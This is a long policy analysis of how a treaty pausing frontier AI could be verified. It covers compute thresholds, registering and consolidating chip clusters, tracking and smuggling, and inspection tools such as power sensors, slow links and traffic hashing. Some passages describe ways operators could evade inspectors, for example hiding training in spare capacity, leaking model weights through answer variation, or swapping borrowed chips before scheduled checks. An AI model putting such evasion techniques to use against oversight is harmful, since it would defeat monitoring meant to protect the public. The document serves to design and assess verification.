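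One proposal is to replace customers' legal names with identifiers. This would protect customers from casual snooping, but records can only be compared if each customer has the same identifier everywhere, so somebody has to keep a list linking identifiers to customers. The shared records also have to include jobs well below the legal limit, because an illegal run could be split into jobs of that size. Most of these jobs will belong to customers who have done nothing wrong. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of such reports would be a uniquely attractive target for spies.

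The method also aims for less than a halt would need. Seferis and Fist count it as a success if a cheat would need three years or more to train a model in secret, because by then the rest of the field will have advanced. Under a halt, the field isn't supposed to advance, so a model that took three years to train in secret could still be the most capable in the world.

### Does FLOP measure danger?

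All of this is worth doing only if the amount of computation helps predict how dangerous a model is. Hooker (2024), who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that it predicts too little. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over some other number.

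Part of her evidence is that small models keep beating large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of parameters doesn't measure training compute. Training a small model on a huge amount of text can take more FLOP than training a larger one on less.

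Her objection about what happens outside the main training run is harder to answer. A finished model gets better if it can reason at length before answering, search for information or use other software, and hardly any of this adds to its training FLOP. She cites an estimate that some of these techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times. She also points out that one model had already exceeded the executive order's threshold for biological models, 10²³ FLOP, by a factor of six, yet didn't seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

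Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's essay lacks nuance, but they accept that training compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in training, fewer errors tend to mean more abilities, and more abilities tend to mean more risk, but each of these links is loose. They argue that a threshold should only be a first filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests then determine what the developer has to do. They compare this to environmental regulation in the United States, where a full risk assessment follows only if the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level.

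If the best defence of compute thresholds is that they serve as a filter, that defence doesn't justify a compute cap. When a filter catches a harmless model, the mistake can be corrected because the model is tested and released. Under a cap, nobody builds the model, so nobody finds out that it would have been harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds are too imperfect to determine when a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. The draft treaties do the reverse, setting the threshold for an outright ban below the one the European Union uses for safety tests and reports.

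*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports a pause, accepts that compute is an indirect measure but prefers it to tests, which can't cover every danger an advanced system might pose. Regulators can also apply a compute limit before training starts. If one mistake could be catastrophic, banning some harmless models may be justified. But that reasoning doesn't address dangerous models trained below the limit.

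Hooker's remedy wouldn't work for a cap either. She recommends a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, combined with other measures of risk. That makes sense for deciding which models to examine, but if it were used as a ban, removing the largest models each year would lower the next year's threshold, until very little was legal.

### What later work changed

Since 2024 the evidence has mostly moved in Hooker's direction. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written in 2025 with contributors from Google DeepMind, describes how much of a model's ability now comes from reasoning training, a late stage in which the model practises solving problems step by step. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, after what was probably less than 10% of additional compute. (OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1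 was built on GPT-4o, so this is partly guesswork.)

This undermines Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only the first, general stage of training. They made it partly because later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute, but Epoch AI thought reasoning training could soon take up most of the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists inference, later adjustments that use little compute, and distillation as gaps in the thresholds. In distillation, a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, so it gets much of the benefit of the larger model's training without that training's FLOP counting toward its own total.

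FLOP is private to measure largely because it leaves out so much. Regulators could count more kinds of computation, but each addition would make the measure more intrusive. To count distillation, an inspector would have to know which larger model the small one learned from. To count inference, the inspector would have to measure how much people use the finished product. Counting every later adjustment would bring in the many companies that adapt other people's models, which is one reason Heim and Koessler wanted to leave those adjustments out.

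Even so, Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to appear first among the developers who spend the most on compute. Counting large clusters is still a good first step for a government that wants to know which companies to watch, and it reveals almost nothing about anyone else.

Hardware is a narrow and privacy-friendly thing to regulate when the threshold is high and the purpose is to find the few organizations that could train a frontier model. Inspectors can also use chip counts to clear everyone who has too few chips to break a limit. Regulating hardware is much less narrow at the thresholds in the draft treaties. A chip count can't show whether the owners of large clusters have complied, and their customers' privacy depends on what else the inspectors ask to see.

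## What would it take to bring the world's AI chips under monitoring?

Before inspectors can check what AI chips are doing, they have to know where the chips are. The MIRI agreement deals with this by consolidating chips in a limited number of declared facilities, where they can be monitored. This is fairly easy for the largest sites, because their owners and addresses are mostly public. Small clusters cause most of the difficulty, and looking for them would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

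### Why sixteen chips?

The duty to consolidate covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues expect very few individuals to own that many. Three standard servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would exceed this limit. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if they work together over a network, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers.

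The number comes from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, at half its top speed, performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, which gives:

- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7 days, to reach the size at which a run needs approval;
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years, to reach the size that the agreement bans.

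A thousand chips would reach the banned size in about 12 days. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could easily do a run that they should have reported, but would need about two years to do a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues call the chip speed they assume realistic but optimistic. At the slower speed assumed earlier for an H100, the forbidden run would take almost five years on 16 chips.

The argument is weaker for models that already exist. Further training of those models is limited to 10²³ FLOP, which 16 chips would reach in 73 days. Someone with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 could then exceed the limit on equipment that nobody has to declare. Scher and colleagues don't discuss this case when they explain the 16-chip threshold, although they say it might have to drop to eight.

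Other proposals set much higher thresholds, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several of them. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would require licenses for computing clusters starting at 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would start at ten times that. The thresholds can be this high because both proposals ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which a thousand H100s would take 32 years to reach. A government that wants a lower limit on training has to look for smaller clusters.

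### What happens to the owner

Each government has 120 days from the start of the agreement to find the clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. In that time it also sends the technical body a register of each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It then updates the register at least every 90 days. If a country has too many sites to monitor, the technical body can tell it to use fewer.

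Owners keep their chips, but clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move to larger facilities. A data center with more than 10,000 can usually stay where it is and continue permitted work once it has tamper-proof equipment and better physical security. The appendix on consolidation doesn't give a rule for sites in between. A university department with 24 H100s would have to send them to a larger facility, and its researchers would then use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't think this is very onerous, since many people already rent chips in the cloud. That seems right for most owners, but a hospital that bought its own chips to keep patient data in the building could no longer use them that way.

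Once a chip is on the register, its owner can't freely move it or throw it away. Any planned transfer, even within one country, needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors may observe it. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials have supervised its destruction and issued a certificate. Selling its parts without permission is illegal. Without these rules, an owner could write off a few hundred chips as defective and have them repaired somewhere else.

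People with 16 chips or fewer can keep them wherever they like, as long as they don't pool them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments must still make a reasonable effort to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so they might have a record of someone who buys two chips even though the buyer doesn't have to register them.

### From satellites to sting operations

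An appendix to the agreement sets out a timetable by cluster size and rates eleven methods a government could use within its own borders. The largest clusters come first because they could exceed the limit fastest and are the easiest to find.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring | Domestic methods that the appendix rates very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
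| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites and aircraft, interviews |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
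| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Monitoring would start with a legal duty to report clusters of every size. To check the reports, officials would get several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Where the records and reports disagree, officials could send an inspector. Scher and colleagues note that anyone who walks into a large data center would recognize it as one.

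For clusters of about 100 chips, sales records become less reliable and the table no longer lists satellites. Officials would instead pose as chip buyers or sellers, infiltrate smuggling networks and watch repair shops. They could also compensate owners who come forward, either by buying their chips or by offering cheap electricity in a monitored facility. Compensation is the least intrusive way to find small clusters, and the appendix rates it as highly as sting operations.

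The methods generally get more personal as the clusters shrink, but interviews are an exception. According to the appendix, interviews with researchers, cooling technicians and hardware sellers are very useful for clusters of 100 chips or more but only somewhat useful for clusters of 16, which may have no staff besides the owner. A sting operation, unlike a satellite picture, requires deceiving a particular person, who may turn out to be a student selling an old server. How far the police could go would depend on each country's laws on searches and seizures.

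Tying location tracking to software updates would reach chip owners of every size. From the first day, any chip that receives a performance or security update would also have to accept tracking. Owners could avoid this by declining updates, but their chips' software would then be out of date and possibly insecure. Scher and colleagues admit that the method wouldn't stop a determined government, and they treat it as a supplement to other measures.

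The number of sites to check also rises quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these probably had few AI chips or none, but an inspector couldn't always tell from outside. Visiting all of them in the first 100 days would take between 100 and 300 inspections a day. Sales records would rule out many sites, but the timetable would work only if those records were reliable.

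### 120 days or two years?

The timetable in the agreement's appendix conflicts with Article V. The article requires each country to locate and consolidate all of its covered clusters within 120 days, but the appendix gives governments two years to deal with clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

The article and the appendix can be partly reconciled. Under the appendix, owners are expected to have reported every covered cluster by day 100, so the rest of the two years could be for finding those who didn't. But the article makes the government responsible for finding them, with no exception for clusters whose owners lied. Suppose American intelligence finds 60 undeclared chips in Shenzhen in the eighth month. China would have broken the agreement according to the article but would still be on schedule according to the appendix. Two governments that already suspect each other would want to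 resolve this conflict before signing.

Scher and colleagues discuss a tiered version of Article V, which would begin with sites above 100,000 chips and then move to smaller ones. This approach would match what inspectors can do, but Scher and colleagues worry that it would give states more time to hide chips and set up secret sites.

Governments could meet the first deadline, monitoring every cluster above 10,000 chips on day 1, only if they had already located those clusters. According to the appendix, they would already be tracking all clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement begins. Moving the smaller clusters could take longer than finding them, because the facilities receiving them may first need new buildings.

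### How many chips are there?

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, covers 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computers. The largest by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It would reach the banned training size in about 15 minutes at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, if all its chips could work on one model with no loss of efficiency. The next largest is Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about one million, and neither site would take undercover work to find.

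The 96 sites are only part of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten use earlier figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The sites Epoch AI had mapped by then held only 15% of the chips. That share is probably out of date, since the five largest sites on the current list have about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, though the world total has grown too. It is much easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is. Unlike Epoch AI, a government could ask the owners, so an official register should quickly fill in most of the missing locations.

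Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Outside the United States, it can be hard to find out who operates a data center. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 other countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. They couldn't identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the total investment. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but 48% by value. The US government could therefore learn a lot about foreign data centers by asking American companies, even if the host country hadn't joined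 the agreement, though the host might see that as an infringement of its sovereignty. These figures cover data centers of all kinds and rely on what companies and governments chose to announce. Richardson and colleagues also warn that Chinese projects are underrepresented.

### Following new chips out of the factory

Under Article VI, monitoring of new AI chips would begin at the factories that make their processors and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until the finished chips are installed in a declared cluster. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track what it makes.

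Read literally, this would prevent anyone from installing new AI chips outside a declared facility. A small lab could keep the eight chips it has but couldn't replace them. That probably isn't the intention, because Scher and colleagues want governments to watch ordinary sales for signs of new clusters, which would be pointless if there were no such sales. The draft should state whether new chips can be installed outside declared facilities.

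Sales of AI chips between member countries would normally get approval. Each sale of chip factory equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither AI chips nor factory equipment, and would need permission to buy other advanced chips. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year.

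Following new chips looks much easier than finding old ones. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. AI chips are also easy to tell apart from the phone chips made in similar factories. China's domestic chip industry would make monitoring harder, but inspectors could still start from a short list of factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed similar monitoring for thirteen years, with inspectors stationed outside former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles big enough to carry a missile.

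Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips still works when the size of a dangerous cluster falls, whereas looking for hidden ones eventually fails. Inspectors follow a new chip from a known starting point, so it matters less whether it ends up in a group of 10,000 or a group of 50. Thieves could more easily take 50 chips in transit, but the tracking would show that they were missing. With an undeclared cluster, there may be no sign that anything is missing. (The chances of foreign intelligence finding one are a separate question.)

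Monitoring the supply chain is also much less intrusive for the public. It reveals a lot about a few very large companies, including some of their trade secrets, and hardly anything about anyone else. The more reliably inspectors can track new chips, the more the search for small clusters becomes a one-time job limited to chips people already owned when the agreement began.

### Smuggled chips and location checks

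The oldest records will be wrong about some of those chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably reached China this way. Just 1,000 of them, a hundredth of the lower estimate, would be enough for a banned training run in 12 days. Sales records would show these chips in Singapore or Malaysia, if at all. Their owners have an additional reason not to report them, since doing so could expose their suppliers.

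In 2026, American efforts to stop smuggling led to the first large-scale location checks on AI chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying a chip's identity and location. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that the US Commerce Department can use the results in audits, and that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center processors. Those processors are about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

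The software uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Delays are useful because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within two thousandths of a second, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, so it isn't in Shanghai. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner than distance allows. The check could still fail if someone copied the chip's digital identity to another machine near Singapore. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites in person, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

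Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

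In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement a few weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe, although tracking chips is much easier when customers cooperate than when they want to hide them.

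The Chip Security Act is less strict than its name suggests. It would let the Commerce Department choose among location signals, company statements and inspections, and give it up to a year to impose a requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random or very short-notice ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips for the day to replace missing ones.

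A global register would need much more than this bill. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, so it would miss those that stay there and those that Chinese companies make. The information would go to the American government. China is unlikely to accept an American company's software as proof of where American chips are, or to let that software report on China's own chips.

### Could something simpler replace consolidation?

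If chips could reliably report their own location and use, nobody would have to move them. Scher and colleagues hope for this eventually but don't think it is possible yet. They rely on a 2024 estimate that developing mechanisms secure against a capable government that feared getting caught would take two to five years. Weaker versions might take only months. Owners would then have to replace their chips, which could take another four years, or add the mechanisms to existing ones, which Scher and colleagues think could take one or two.

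Remote monitoring would let university departments keep their servers. But technicians can't retrofit a chip they can't find, so governments would still need most of the search described above. Remote monitoring could also be more intrusive than consolidation in one respect. Once the mechanism is built into every new chip, governments could, at little expense, monitor people who own only one or two chips, whom the MIRI agreement leaves alone.

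If governments can't monitor AI chip production or prevent smuggling, the agreement's fallback is to ban production. Inspectors would still visit the factories to check that they had closed or were making only other kinds of chips, but there would be no new AI chips to track. The ban would not address the roughly 20 million existing AI chips, and as those wore out and couldn't be replaced, permitted uses would gradually end too.

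The most drastic option is to destroy the existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments also dismantled the supply chain, a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. Other countries would have plenty of time to notice. A breakout could be much faster if working chips remained. Inspectors would still have to search for small clusters, and owners would probably hide their chips more determinedly if they expected to lose them for good, but inspectors would no longer need to keep checking what declared chips are doing. Scher and colleagues don't think the extra time is clearly worth losing everything useful the chips do, because they expect inspectors to be able to tell permitted work from forbidden training.

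## What must inspectors see inside a declared data center?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on 10,000 H100s in a declared data center, under the limits in the MIRI agreement. Inspectors have counted the chips and know that none has left the building. They still have to find out whether the chips are only answering customers' questions or are also training a model, a task known as chip-use verification. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, all 10,000 chips would reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A hundred of them could give an existing model 10²³ FLOP of further training, the most the agreement allows, in 29 days while the other 9,900 kept serving customers.

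An inspector who could read everything on the machines could quickly tell whether the data center was complying, but would also see the model's weights, the company's code and its customers' conversations. No company would want that, and few governments would let a rival's inspectors have such access. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check compliance while revealing as little as possible about the work itself.

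### From snapshots to six layers

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* presents one of the first detailed plans. Under this plan, software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and inspectors later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The company has to show which training run produced each set of weights, using records that the inspectors can partly re-run. A large training run occupies so many chips for so long that even a small sample would probably include one of them. Inspectors don't need to read the weights, but they do need to trust the fingerprinting software, which runs on chips in the company's own building.

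*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, intended to avoid reliance on any single tool. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. A full version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six.

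Baker and colleagues think that the layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until research progresses substantially. Their analysis covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. The hundred chips in the example would finish in one month, well below the scale these layers are meant for.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) proposed "digital perimeters", which record evidence of the data entering and leaving a cluster. An Oxford research paper from April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues), turned a similar idea into a hardware design. The design is about as detailed as any yet published for a device between a data center and the outside world.

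### What a power sensor can tell

The current a chip draws rises and falls with its work. Training repeats a cycle in which the model processes a batch of data and then updates its weights, whereas chips running a chatbot work when customers send messages. A sensor clamped around the power cable can record these patterns without reading any data.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), a program that had learned from labelled examples distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for kinds of model it hadn't seen. When a light form of training was diluted with other work, a disguise the program hadn't encountered, it caught between 48% and 88% of it. A second test, which looks for each update of the weights, raised detection to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from the chips'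 own sensors and reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43% against the same kind of disguise.

A company that wants to cheat will probably find disguises that inspectors haven't thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore recorded only the permitted work on one Nvidia H200 (a newer chip than the H100) and flagged everything that looked different. The check caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in chatbot-style work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

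These results come from a single chip running a tiny model of 168 million parameters. If each of the company's 10,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 1,100 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is very uncertain because it is based on only one false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms that didn't come from many chips at once, but then they could miss training that used only a hundred chips.

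The recording of permitted work is also easy to spoil. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold completely hid the training that was hardest to detect. So inspectors have to know what the chip is doing while they record it, which is the information the sensor was meant to provide. They would also have to record every kind of work the company declares, over several days. When the monitor was set using recordings from a single day, it flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

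Sensors could instead cover a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the regular rise and fall that training causes in a data center's total power draw, but so far only in simulations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, estimates how much computation could be hidden at a given power reading. The estimate gets much more precise if inspectors can also re-run the declared work, presumably because they then know how much power it should have used.

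A rough meter reading reveals little beyond how busy the company is, but finer recordings may reveal more. Researchers have worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable, so a sensor precise enough to recognize a disguised workload might also pick up design secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes this as a general problem, since each extra assurance may expose something valuable.

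### Slow links

Inspectors could also require a network that is too slow for large-scale training. When many chips train one model, they have to exchange their updates, often after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is two terabytes, which would take about 44 hours over a link that carries 100 megabits a second.

Sending replies to customers takes much less bandwidth. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chip produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and that each token takes up about 200 bytes once packaged for sending. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, and at that rate they would need only about 51 megabits a second to send their output. So the agreement could allow fast links within groups of 16 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chatbot would still work,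 and inspectors would learn only how the building is wired.

Each of the 625 groups could still train a model by itself, reaching 10²³ FLOP in about six months. Developers have also found ways to exchange updates less often. Large models usually run more efficiently on more than 16 chips, so companies would probably ask for bigger groups, which could train faster. The equipment is ordinary, but inspectors would have to walk through the building to check for extra cables.

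### Fingerprints of the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It calculates a hash of the data passing through, which is a short string of numbers that acts as a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Months later, the inspectors can pick a hash and demand the data behind it, and the company can't substitute other data because its hash wouldn't match.

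Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The hashes travel to the inspectors through an optical fiber with a passive splitter, which sends the company a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the company can confirm that only hashes are leaving. The device also changes the timing of the data and overwrites unused or arbitrary fields, since the company could hide messages in either. Both sides jointly generate the random numbers this requires, so neither can choose them.

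The largest remaining leak is through the chatbot's answers. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results, so inspectors who re-run an answer have to tolerate small differences, and a company could encode data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a company could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days from a fully busy cluster of 200,000 chips, or in about 46 days from the 10,000 chips in the example. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers have already published software that does so.

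A more basic limitation is that the device doesn't stop anyone from training a forbidden model. It only makes the model hard to get out of the building, so a company could keep it inside and wait for the agreement to collapse.

The device doesn't exist yet. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits a second. But existing network equipment does similar work at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

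### Checking a sample of the declared work

Hashes are useful only if inspectors have something to compare them with. The company would declare which model, software and settings it was using, and inspectors would re-run a random sample of the work to see if they got the same answers. The sample can be small, however many records there are. If 1% of the records were false, re-running 500 would give inspectors a more than 99% chance of finding at least one false record.

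Amodo Design, a British hardware company, is building a pilot of this on one rack of H200s, with network taps and a method that allows for small differences between runs. The company says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such systems should let outsiders check a narrow set of claims while weights, training data and customer data stay private. Inspectors could save work by re-running only parts of a computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a model's layers into blocks, records a hash of the data passing between them, and later recomputes only the blocks the checker picks. The method covers both training and inference, so it could also help with permitted training runs.

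Another approach requires no re-running. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves mathematically that a particular model wrote a particular answer, without revealing the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds.

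The difficulty is that producing the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and 94 times under the heaviest load. If the company in the example proved every answer, its 10,000 chips would do the work of about 140. Proving one randomly chosen answer in a thousand would add only about 7% to the chip time. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). That seems fair, but an inspector can't use a proof about one answer to determine what other chips were doing.

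Re-running has the same gap, because a company could honestly declare all of its conversations and secretly train on chips it said were idle. To catch this, inspectors have to add up the computation the declared work needed and compare it with how much the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

Eight chips working for a year can perform 10²³ FLOP, so to rule out that much hidden training, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.08% of the company's capacity. Even to rule out 10²⁴ FLOP, they could miss no more than 0.8%. Running a chatbot leaves some capacity unused, partly because demand falls at night. Even a busy chip can have arithmetic capacity to spare, because generating text depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory. The training that Kimpson found hardest to spot ran alongside the chatbot work on the same chip and used its spare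 capacity. Keeping the accounting error below 1% looks very ambitious when measuring from outside, so inspectors would need power patterns or restricted links as well.

### A data center that both sides trust

The re-running requires the model's weights and real conversations, which the company wants to hide. Inspectors would get a copy of both if they did it on their own computers, but they would have no reason to believe the result if the company did it.

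The usual proposal is a small, separate cluster that both sides guard. The company delivers the weights and the sampled records, a program that both sides have examined compares the answers, and only the result of that comparison leaves the building. Afterwards, someone has to erase the machines and prove that they were erased. If inspectors re-ran one answer in a thousand, about ten chips could check the work of 10,000, so the cluster itself would be cheap.

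Securing it would be harder. The building would contain some of the most valuable files in the world, and a single hidden transmitter could send them to a rival. A dishonest program could also leak secrets by encoding them in the order or timing of its pass and fail verdicts. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the problems that still need work.

Private checks would also put a new burden on customers, because the company would have to keep everything it might later need to produce for a check, for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues assume traffic at which 10,000 busy chips would send out about 350 terabytes a day. They consider the storage cheap, but the stored data would include private conversations, and the company could not delete one at a customer's request without destroying evidence.

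### Functions built into the chips

Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if chips could produce trustworthy records of their own activity. Some chips already have part of the technology this requires. Nvidia's H100 can run programs in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter, and it can produce a signed statement about the software it is running. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the start-up Lucid Computing is writing software for these protected areas that would give outsiders only yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether a chip is training a model.

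An inspector who received only a yes or no would learn about as little as possible. But companies designed these features to protect customers from hackers and prying cloud providers, and under an agreement they would have to withstand a government that physically holds the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that they need more research before anyone uses them for governance. China and the United States would also have to trust each other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a capable opponent, which is partly why they avoided chips that both sides must trust.

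Another possibility is to build chips that can't usefully train AI models. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years, during which factories would make only "inference-only" chips. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, writes in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would restrict some operations that training needs and could run only approved models. Some might have one model's weights built permanently into their circuits, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group.

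If the company ran its chatbot on such chips, inspectors could confirm which chips it had and check nothing else. This method would probably reveal the least about customers. But it wouldn't help in the first years of a pause, because existing chips would have to stay in use until factories had made enough new ones. Whoever approved the models would also control what everyone else could run. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a verification tool can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

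### What the chatbot company would reveal

With every technical layer in place, the company in the example would expose roughly the following.

| Layer | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | When chips are busy, and whether the pattern matches declared work | Text, code and weights, though fine readings may hint at the model's design | Tests on single servers or chips; simulations of whole sites |
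| Slow links | Wiring and link speeds | Everything the chips process | Ordinary equipment, with physical checks |
| Workload declaration | Model versions, settings, amount of use | Weights and conversations | Possible now, but only as good as the company's word |
| Re-running a sample | Whether sampled answers came from the declared model | Contents, if a trusted cluster does the work | Pilot on one rack |
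| Traffic fingerprints | Hashes and the rough amount of traffic | Contents, until a check in the trusted cluster | Design only |
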